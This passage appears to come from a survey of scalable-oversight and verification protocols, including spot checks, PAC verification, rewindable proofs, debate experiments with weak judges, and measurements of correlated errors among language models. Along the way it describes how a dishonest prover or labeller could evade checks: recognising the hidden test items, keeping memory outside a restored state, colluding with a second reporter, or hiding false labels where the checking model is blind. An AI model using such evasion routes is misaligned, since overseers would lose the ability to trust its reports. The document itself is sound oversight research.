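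These results assume that the companies are rational, that the task has one reproducible answer, and that nobody can easily guess it. They also leave out bribes from outsiders. If a rival of the client offers a bribe for a wrong answer, the deposit has to exceed the bribe as well. A client who doesn't know what a false result is worth to others can't tell how large a deposit to demand.

Labels based on human judgement break the assumption about guessing. In the legal collection described earlier, only 0.3% of documents were relevant to one request. Two reviewers who marked everything irrelevant without reading it would agree every time, even without conspiring, and payment for agreement would reward them both.

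The two reporters may also be the same party. Some rollups could pay participants for proving they ran the program, but one operator can run it once and claim the reward under many names. Anchuri and colleagues calculate when this stops being worthwhile. If running the program costs *c*, each extra identity costs *d*, and the total reward doesn't fall as more identities register, the reward can support at most 1 + 2*d*/*c* independent operators with one identity each. They put *d* at $0.91 an hour on Arbitrum One, so the limit there is two operators. Making each proof cover 16 times as much data raises the limit to 29. A reward that shrinks when too many identities register could support 30 at the original cost. Whistleblower payments don't solve this, because an operator has no reason to report itself.

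The payment rule least exposed to collusion ignores the second report and pays people according to spot checks alone. An alternative, described in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), is *peer prediction*, which rewards people according to how well their reports correlate with other people's. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under natural conditions, combining spot checks with any of the general peer-prediction methods its authors knew of increases the number of reports the expert must check. This is probably because payments for agreement also reward people who agree without doing the work, so the spot checks have to outweigh that income too.

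In the solver-auditor example, a reward gap of more than 14, combined with random review of 5% of answers, would keep the solver honest even if the auditor had agreed never to flag anything. This works only if the judge is not part of the agreement, and an auditor that flags nothing no longer helps find the remaining errors.

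## Proofs from a single untrusted party

Most of the guarantees so far need a second party who is honest, or who at least gains from exposing a lie. A verifier who deals with only one party has to compare that party's answers with something else. The verifier may already know the correct labels of a few items, be able to ask an expert a few questions, or control the computer that the prover runs on.

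### What PAC verification promises

Suppose a client pays a company to train a classifier on data that only the company has. Refereed delegation could show that the company ran the agreed program, but the data might have been poor, and even good training sometimes produces a bad classifier. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed checking the classifier's quality instead. They call this *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct" learning.

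Let *L*(*h*) be the error rate of a classifier *h*, and *L*(*H*) the lowest error rate that any rule in the hypothesis class *H* can achieve. The verifier chooses an additive error η and a failure probability δ. At the end it either rejects or adopts a classifier, and the protocol must have two properties:

- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier adopts a classifier with *L*(*h*) ≤ α*L*(*H*) + η, with probability at least 1 − δ.
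- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the verifier adopts a classifier that breaks this limit with probability at most δ.

As in refereed learning, α is a multiplicative error. The ideal is α = 1.

A few hundred labelled examples give a fair estimate of *L*(*h*), but *L*(*H*) is harder to establish. A classifier that errs on 15% of inputs may be excellent if every other rule does worse, or poor if some rule errs on only 2%. If the data is realizable, *L*(*H*) is zero and the problem disappears, but with noisy data the prover has to convince the verifier that no rule does much better than *h*. Some scientific claims have the same form. For example, "No genetic variant on this chromosome is associated with the disease" means that no rule based on one of these variants predicts the disease noticeably better than a rule that ignores them.

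### Hiding known labels among the questions

The simplest protocol suits cases where unlabelled inputs are easy to get and labels are hard to get. Each input must have one true label, and the prover must be able to look it up. The verifier can get correct labels only for randomly drawn inputs.

1. The verifier draws *k* random inputs with their correct labels, and many more without labels.
2. It shuffles all the inputs together and sends them to the prover without any labels.
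3. The prover returns a label for every input.
4. The verifier rejects if the prover has mislabelled any of the *k* known inputs.
5. Otherwise it trains on all the prover's labels, by choosing the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on them.

The known labels act as a second report on a random part of the data. The prover doesn't know which part, so it can't be honest there and lie elsewhere.

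Goldwasser and colleagues set *k* = 4 ln(2/δ)/η. With η = δ = 0.05, the verifier needs 296 correct labels, no matter how complicated the class is. But the total number of inputs grows with the class's *VC dimension* *d*, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. This total is on the order of (*d* + ln(1/δ))/η². For cut-offs on a score, *d* = 1. For a class with *d* = 100, the formula gives about 41,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors. A learner without a prover would need correct labels for all of them.

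Suppose the verifier sends 40,000 inputs. A prover who falsifies 500 of the labels (1.25%, or η/4) has a 2.4% chance of escaping detection. One who falsifies ten has a 93% chance, but ten false labels can hardly affect the result. False labels can make the chosen rule look better than it is and the best rule look worse. If at most a share η/4 of the labels are false, these two effects add up to at most η/2. The other η/2 allows for chance differences between the sample and the population. The guarantee is of little use in document review, because ten false labels could hide all the evidence there.

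The protocol saves labels but not computing time, because the verifier still does the training. It also fails if the prover can recognise the known inputs, for example because a hospital's labelled scans all come from an older machine. The protocol doesn't tolerate honest disagreement either, so an honest prover who differs from the verifier's source on 1% of items would pass all 296 checks only about 5% of the time.

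Known labels can even help a verifier that needs labels for inputs it chooses itself. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for functions built from a small number of parities, each of which records whether an odd or even number of certain features is present. The learning algorithm flips one feature in many inputs and asks for the resulting labels, then repeats this for every other feature. The verifier secretly picks one feature, flips it in the inputs whose labels it knows, and gives the algorithm the results to work from. When the algorithm flips that feature again, the known inputs reappear among the questions, and the verifier can check the prover's answers to them. Under a standard assumption, nobody can learn these functions efficiently from random examples alone, so here the prover makes the task possible rather than just easier.

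### When a prover saves samples and when it can't

A prover can sometimes give a short proof that every rule in a class is bad. Suppose the allowed rules are cut-offs on a score from 0 to 100. The prover says that 4% of all emails are relevant but score below 40, and another 4% are irrelevant but score 60 or more. A cut-off of 40 or higher gets the first group wrong, and a lower one gets the second group wrong. Every cut-off therefore mislabels at least 4% of emails, and the verifier can confirm the two percentages with a fixed number of labelled samples.

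Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of *d* separate cut-offs, each for its own range of scores. The prover sends one such proof for each range. The verifier tests whether the errors are spread over the ranges as the prover says, rather than checking each proof separately. This takes on the order of √*d* samples, while learning takes on the order of *d*. For *d* = 10,000, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proofs may establish only half of the true minimum error, so α is 2. A learner with the same allowance still needs roughly *d* samples, so the allowance doesn't explain the saving.

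For another class, the prover's help barely reduces the number of samples the verifier needs. There are on the order of *d*² possible inputs, and each rule labels a randomly chosen half of them 1 and the other half 0. In the hard case every true label is 1, but the verifier doesn't know which inputs occur. Each rule is wrong on the half that it labels 0, so the best rule is the one whose wrong half occurs least often. A sample much smaller than *d* rarely contains the same input twice, so the verifier can't reliably tell whether all the inputs occur or only half of them. The prover can describe how often each input occurs, but the verifier needs on the order of *d* samples to check the description, about as many as learning takes.

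This doesn't contradict the saving from hidden labels. In the hard case the labels are all the same, so the verifier learns nothing from them and lacks only inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) calls verification distribution-specific if the distribution of inputs is fixed in advance and distribution-free if it can be anything. The hidden-label protocol is distribution-specific. For general verification, *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) cites a lower bound on the order of √*d*/η² samples for certain classes, even with a prover's help.

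### Checking payments for data and claims about models

Data attribution estimates how much each training example influenced a model. A company that pays its data suppliers according to these scores has a reason to falsify them. The scores can take a great deal of computation to produce. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) cites a study that trained three million small image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset.

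As in PAC verification, the verifier has to compare the company's scores with the best possible ones. Retraining a few models to measure how well the company's scores predict the results isn't enough. If the company halved every score to save half the money, the verifier might measure a mean squared error of 0.22 without knowing that the best possible scores would give 0.022. Karchmer and colleagues make the comparison with on the order of 1/η³ retrainings if the verifier works alone. If the prover does most of the retraining and the verifier repeats a random part of it, the verifier needs only on the order of 1/η², whatever the size of the dataset. For η = 0.1, that is 100 retrainings instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The analysis assumes that retraining with the same random seed gives the same result, which ordinary GPUs don't guarantee.

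Couteau and colleagues apply the idea to claims about a finished model, such as the share of its answers that are harmful. Suppose an auditor wants to accept a claimed percentage that is within 1 point of the truth and reject one that is off by more than 6, a gap *g* of 5 points, or 0.05. The auditor samples on the order of 1/*g*² = 400 inputs, the company grades the model's answers to them, and the auditor regrades only about 1/*g* = 20 of those answers.

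They also allow for honest disagreement between graders. The company states the total of its grades and then splits it repeatedly into smaller totals, until the auditor reaches one randomly selected answer and grades it. The auditor rejects with a probability equal to the difference between the two grades, so an honest company is penalised only for actual disagreement. If the graders disagree completely on 1% of answers, the effective gap shrinks by twice that, from 5 points to 3, and the auditor's work rises to about 56 grades. At 2.5% disagreement, the gap closes and the guarantee disappears. Two careful graders could easily disagree more often than that on questions of safety or ethics.

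### Why the proof must work for any oracle

PAC verification compares a classifier with labels, but a verifier may instead want to check the result of a long procedure that calls on human judgement thousands of times. By the 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE, a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince an efficient verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. The proof rewrites every step of the computation as an equation and then evaluates the equations at numbers that never arise in the computation. This doesn't work for human judgement, because no equation predicts what a lawyer will say about a given page, and the lawyer can only judge pages that exist, not the extra values the method needs.

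A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for any oracle, whatever happens inside it. The alignment team at UK AISI considers this essential for any proof system meant for AI safety. Guan and colleagues add that a guarantee shouldn't depend on how the source of the answers works, because nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do. A developer could replace the lawyer with a neural network, whose equations are known, but the proof would then establish what the network outputs, not what the lawyer would have said.

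Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient system of this kind covers all computations. If the result depends on every one of a million unpredictable oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all. Debate avoids this limit because an honest opponent tells the verifier which answer to check. With only one prover, either the oracle or the computation must have a special structure.

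Chen and colleagues study both options. If a low-degree polynomial generates the oracle's answers, the verifier needs only one query. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree at no more than 100 points, so checking one random point out of a million exposes a false polynomial with probability at least 99.99%. Engineers can extend a database into such a polynomial. No one knows how to do the same for human judgement, but Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple model could learn to imitate.

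### Robust computations

The other option is to require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers.

The prover writes down an answer to every question used in the procedure and shows that these answers lead to the claimed output. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false, because the procedure still gives the right output if at most that fraction are false. With ε = 0.05, a randomly chosen answer is true with probability below 0.95, so 90 random checks find no false answer with probability below 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The number of checks does not depend on the number of questions.

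Chen and colleagues argue that procedures based on human judgement should be robust to a few mistakes anyway, since people make mistakes and a result that a few of them can overturn means little. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This procedure is robust only if the final result depends on many answers at once, as in an opinion poll. In the regulator's case, one false answer among 24,000 is enough to invent or hide a violation, so the verifier would have to check nearly all of them. If 15 lawyers judge each page and the majority decides, a liar has to falsify at most eight answers to change the verdict on a page, which is an even smaller share of what are now 360,000 answers. The verifier would have to check about 158,000 of them to have a 99% chance of catching at least one of the eight. Majority votes on single pages protect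 against scattered human errors, but not against a liar who can put all the false answers on one page.

A procedure that chooses its questions based on earlier answers can also fail to be robust, however many questions it asks. If the first answer decides which contract the next 1,000 questions are about, a liar can falsify that answer and tell the truth from then on. Under the definition, a later answer is false only if it is wrong for the question actually asked, so the liar has given only one false answer.

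The verifier also has to know ε before it can decide how many answers to check. If 50.1% of people would really say no, changing 0.2% of the answers reverses the vote. For a simple vote, the verifier can fix this by accepting a yes only if at least 55% of the recorded answers are yes. A liar then has to falsify at least 5% of the answers to turn a true no into a yes.

### Restoring the prover's saved state

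The verifier must still confirm that the recorded answers lead to the output, without repeating the whole computation, and it must stop the prover from changing the record after learning which parts will be checked. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover sends a hash of the record in advance. This is efficient, but a prover with enough computing power could break it.

Guan and colleagues use the fact that a developer who trains a model also controls the computer it runs on. In their *rewindable* proofs, the verifier saves the model's state and restores it before every question:

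1. The prover runs the computation and works out its record, but doesn't send it.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for one symbol of the record.
4. It restores the saved state, so that the prover has no memory of the question, and asks for another symbol.

Suppose the record contains a column of subtotals, and the verifier tests whether two of them add up to a third. A prover that remembers the first two questions can make up a third number that fits. If the verifier restores the prover to its saved state before each question, the prover has to give the third number without knowing what else the verifier has asked. Each reply then depends only on the saved state and the current question, so the answers are as fixed as if the prover had written down the whole record in advance. Cross-examination in debate has a similar effect because it questions separate copies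 of a debater.

A single false step in a long calculation could still escape a random check. The prover therefore encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in a large share of their symbols. The verifier can then test whether the record follows the rules of the computation by reading a few symbols. This test can't detect a false human judgement, because a record that contains one can follow every rule of the program, so the computation has to be robust.

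The theorem of Guan and colleagues covers an ε-robust computation with *n* input bits, *m* output bits, *S* elementary operations and short questions to the oracle. The verifier studies the program once, in time roughly proportional to *n* + *m* + *S*, and can reuse this work for every input. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power. Half of this 1/3 covers the risk of missing the false oracle answers, and the other half covers the risk of error in the remaining tests. The verifier checks (ln 6)/ε oracle answers, which is 36 for ε = 0.05. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation.

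The table compares this protocol with those of Chen and colleagues, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| How the protocol handles the record | Answers checked with the oracle | The verifier's other work grows with | Secure against unlimited computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof, all questions known in advance | 1/ε | the number of oracle questions and the depth of the computation | yes |
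| Interactive proof, questions in *r* successive stages | *r*/ε | the same, multiplied by *r* | yes |
| Hash of the record | 1/ε | the length of the input | no |
| Restoring the prover's state | 1/ε | the length of the input and output, after the one-time study | yes |

Avoiding hashes also saves time. On an ordinary computation without an oracle, the rewound prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system. This is partly because a cheater can privately test forged proofs against a system like Flock until one passes, so its designers must make each attempt extremely unlikely to succeed. A rewound prover gets only one attempt, and the verifier sees it. Guan and colleagues also question whether it is wise to rely on today's cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time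 hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT. If the results hold, they also lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

### The test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier modelled on the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. It is given only six pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly for 59.4% of random sets of six. The program takes many random sets from one image, asks the oracle whether each looks like a certain digit, and outputs the majority answer.

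The researchers ran the protocol on 50 images, using programs that make between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (67 million) oracle queries. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries. For the largest programs the median was 80, which is 840,000 times fewer than the program makes. A cheating prover's chance of success was at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. This limit comes from the theorem and was not tested in the reported runs, which used honest provers, all of which passed.

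The number of queries hardly changed because it depends on ε, and the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. A program with ε = 0.05 would need about 555 queries for the same level of certainty. The verifier's total computing time was less than that of a direct run of the program only above about seven million questions. At the largest size, it was 12% of the direct run's time. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. These comparisons are unfavourable to the protocol because the researchers had computed all the oracle's answers beforehand and only needed to look them up. If each answer took a person ten minutes, the number of queries would matter far more than the computing time.

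The task was too easy to show that the protocol is needed. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could estimate the majority without a prover by sampling about as many selections of pixels as it checks in the protocol. With ε = 0.31, at least 81% of the votes are on the winning side, and a sample of 76 would give the wrong majority with a probability below 1 in 50 million, which is a weaker guarantee than 2⁻⁴⁰ but enough for most purposes. The prover becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the test programs did neither. The researchers also selected images whose smallest program had an ε of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how often a realistic task is robust.

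### What could make a restored model remember

The proof fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. An AI agent that writes notes to a file, sends a message to another program or searches the web could leave itself a record of earlier questions. A clock that isn't reset would also let it tell early questions from late ones. The verifier must therefore isolate the model completely, and the saved state must include the source of any random choices. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, although for a large model each restore means copying its state.

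A developer can meet these conditions for a model on its own machines, and the paper suggests trusted hardware or a virtual machine for other cases. A customer who can reach a model only through a company's servers would have to trust the company to restore the model honestly.

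## Experiments with AI reporters and weak judges

The theorems on debate assume that a challenger will find the false step and that a judge can check it. Recent experiments measure how often language models and people succeed at each task.

### One critique helps some judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simple form of debate on tasks with known answers. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model, the judge, labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge always sees the full problem and solution, so the critic can't help just by revealing hidden evidence, as debaters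 did in some earlier experiments.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

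| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
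| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, they were about equally good, and the judges often summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to tell whether success depended on the critic being better than the judge, on the judge checking the objection, or on the models' general ability.

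The critic's first message produced the whole gain. Removing the later speeches did not significantly change scores in the successful pairings and left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Most of the gain came from judges approving 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. On code, judges still scored lower when a second independent consultant replaced the critic. The size of the gain depended on the judge's prompt, and a simpler one reduced the gain on code from 14 points to 7.3.

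Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one case in which a critic helped the judge and one in which it did not. In the first, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program ruled out only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program. In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for *n* = 0 that was not in the program, and dismissed the objection.

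In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score, so the judge gained about as much as this second reporter had to offer. Neither model had instructions to deceive, so the results show that some weak judges can use an honest objection, but not how the same judges would treat a critic that invented objections or stayed silent about errors.

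### Naming the flaw

A judge can reach the right verdict without understanding what is wrong. But in debate with cross-examination, the challenger has to name the false step, because the judge checks only that step.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately. They assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts had either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. Eight AI models from 2024 and 2025 labelled each solution as correct or flawed and described any error. Another model then compared these descriptions with the experts'.

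| Dataset | Flawed items | Best model's F1 score for the verdict | Best model names the error | Expert comparison for naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 160 | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 191 | 0.80 | 69% | no human baseline |
| Mathematical theorems | 95 | 0.87 | 87% | no human baseline |
| Arguments about programs | 613 | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
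| Arguments about programs with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 294 | not applicable | 40% | 26% |

On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the error. If the best model acted as the challenger on these questions, it would point to the wrong step in up to 31% of flawed solutions, and a judge who checked only that step could rule for the dishonest side. The true figure may be lower because descriptions of errors are hard to compare. Even when the researchers gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution, it agreed with the flawed solution's author about the first error only 79% of the time.

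The last row matters for training on explanations as well as answers. A labeller could attach a false argument to a true label, and neither the models nor the experts would usually find the flaw. Elasky and colleagues found a related problem in pilot debates on mathematics. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic who exposed such a step would have discredited a correct answer.

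### Confirmation bias in human evaluators

People may do no better than weak models, particularly if they already know what the AI answered. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 British freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers told them that most, but not all, of the answers were right. The actual rate was 75%.

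For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Participants without research questions | 74% |
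| Participants with research questions | 73% |

The difference between the two groups was not significant, and someone who accepted every answer would have done as well as either group. After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. The research still had some value, because they gained less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Experts who reviewed the research questions for the twelve wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

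A preliminary experiment came closer to debate, with 192 participants who each answered four questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and participants who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read an AI-written argument for each option reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. One argument per side is a limited form of debate, and the participants were not experts, so the result is weak evidence about the longer protocols.

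These findings seem to conflict with the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the study's conversations about MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model.

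That strategy can score higher than either party alone, even if nobody checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, scoring 70% on two-option questions. If the model is right on 75% of every kind of question, the pair scores 40% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%. But a dishonest model could lie freely about the other 60%. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations. It also doesn't cover the study's second task, on long stories, where the reanalysis found no link between the number of messages and accuracy.

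Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Elasky and colleagues beat that baseline, but with AI judges. In a two-report protocol, the verifier can at least reduce bias by not telling the arbiter which reporter gave which label on a disputed item.

### How often different models make the same mistake

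An arbiter never sees the errors that both reporters share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extensive measurement of shared errors so far. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a test with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

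Specialised tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven leading AI systems that accept images and text all failed 11 of 32 patient cases, and six recommended the same operation for a patient who didn't need one.

Adding more reporters helps surprisingly little. If *n* reporters' errors have an average correlation ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

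*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models that judged how one sentence relates to another. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product data.

| Source | Reporters | Average correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
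| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | the 6 leading models and the 5 small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is. The mixed group in the last row had twice as many effective votes as the leading models alone, but its majority was right less often (91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models).

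Agreement between similar models is weak evidence that a label is true, because such models tend to agree whether they are right or wrong. In the earlier example, two reporters each err on 8% of items, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. Labelling every item twice lowers the error rate only to 5.1% among the labels on which they agree. If their errors were independent, it would fall to 0.75%.

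Even unanimous panels make mistakes. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because the correct answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Repeating the question to one model is no safer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, sampled 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

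Grading errors can make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six questions on which four models gave the same wrong answer. In one, all four gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the average correlation between models from six labs fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after a provisional correction to the grading. The test had only 41 questions, but the change is large enough to cast doubt on any single estimate.

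When reporters disagree, calling the arbiter is more useful than taking a majority vote. On the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A verifier who sent every disagreement to a perfect arbiter would therefore get at least 98.4% right, but might have to escalate a large share of the questions.

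A verifier would benefit from knowing in advance which models fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' texts compress together than separately, after correcting for how often each character occurs. Pairs whose texts had less in common by this measure also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. The rate of shared wrong answers above chance was 48% lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the texts did not predict shared errors in this way. A verifier could use this method to choose a second reporter without any correct labels, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Nobody has tested whether choosing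 reporters this way makes a protocol more accurate.

### Experts who can only rule out an answer

Sometimes no available arbiter knows the right answer. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease but not know what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that such partial knowledge is enough to estimate a labeller's accuracy.

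Suppose each item belongs to one of *K* classes and there is one expert per class. For each item, the verifier picks an expert at random and asks whether the item belongs to that expert's class. If the answer is yes, the verifier has the correct label. If it is no, the expert has ruled out one wrong class, which is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong classes.

When the labeller is wrong, its answer is therefore the class that the expert ruled out with probability 1/(*K* − 1). When it is right, this never happens. If *P* is the share of items on which the labeller's answer is the class ruled out, then

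accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1)*P*.

For example, if *K* = 4 and experts rule out the labeller's answer on 50 of 1,000 items, the labeller's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 5% = 85%. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 1,000 ordinary labels.

To match the precision of one ordinary label, the verifier needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* labels that only rule out a class, where *A* is the labeller's accuracy. That is 3.4 labels in this example, but 71 with 16 classes and an accuracy of 20%. In a test on 496 financial reports from 16 industries, the accuracy estimate was 11% from ruled-out classes, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and 19% from ordinary labels. On medical abstracts, the two estimates were 69% and 70%. Yin and colleagues generated the experts' answers from the known labels, so these tests included no human mistakes.

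Experts' mistakes could change the estimate a lot, because the formula multiplies them by *K* − 1. With 16 classes and a true accuracy of 80%, experts who wrongly rule out the correct class on 1% of items would lower the estimate to about 68%. The random choice of expert also matters, because if experts ruled out only absurd answers that the labeller never gives, *P* would be zero and the estimate would be 100%.

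A verifier checking one labeller can learn more by asking the expert whether the labeller's chosen class is correct than by asking random questions, since a yes or no then shows whether the label is right. But the expert would soon realise that every question contains the AI's answer, which invites confirmation bias. Random questions avoid this, and the verifier can reuse the replies to assess other models.

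### How many errors remain

The simple two-report protocol removes every error if one report is always right and the arbiter never errs. With more realistic parties, some errors remain. Suppose a labeller reports 10,000 labels, 200 of them false. The second reporter misses 20% of the false labels and wrongly disputes 3% of the true ones. The arbiter gets 5% of its rulings wrong.

The second reporter disputes 160 false labels and 294 true ones, so the arbiter makes 454 rulings. It upholds 8 of the false labels and overturns about 15 of the true ones. Another 40 false labels were never disputed, so about 63 errors remain, down by about two thirds from the original 200.

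This count assumes the false labels fall at random. If the second reporter is a public model, the labeller can run it first and find the items on which the model would accept a false label. If 20% of the items are like that, the labeller can choose which 200 to label falsely from among 2,000.

| | False labels at random | False labels where the second reporter is blind |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed false labels | 160 | 0 |
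| Disputed true labels | 294 | 294 |
| Rulings by the arbiter | 454 | 294 |
| Undisputed false labels | 40 | 200 |
| Errors after all rulings | 63 | 215 |
| False share of the agreed labels | 0.42% | 2.06% |

In the second case, the protocol makes the labels slightly worse, because the arbiter corrects nothing and adds 15 errors. The verifier would not notice this from the disputes, because the labeller faces 294 and wins 95% of them, and a labeller with no false labels would face about 300 and win the same share.

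The verifier therefore has to spot-check the labels the reporters agree on. The table gives the random sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label.

| Who checks the sample | False labels at random | False labels where the second reporter is blind |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who is always right | 690 | 143 |
| Three experts, each wrong 5% of the time, who must all reject the label | 800 | 167 |
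| An expert who can only rule out one of three wrong classes at random | 2,060 | 430 |

A single expert with a 5% error rate is not enough, because in a sample of 690 that expert would reject about 34 true labels and only three false ones. In the second row, each rejected label therefore goes to two more experts. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly reject a true label once in 8,000 cases and correctly reject a false one 86% of the time. This adds only about 86 rulings for the sample of 800. But if the experts share a misconception, they will all reject the same true labels.

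Finding one false label doesn't show which case the verifier is in, because a sample of 143 has about a 45% chance of containing at least one even if the false labels are scattered at random. A sample of 690 makes the difference clear, since it would contain about three false labels if they are scattered at random and 14 in the other case.

The sample reveals the problem but removes few of the errors. To find the rest, the verifier needs a second reporter that tends to miss different errors from the first, and should keep the second reporter's identity secret until the labeller has committed to its labels.
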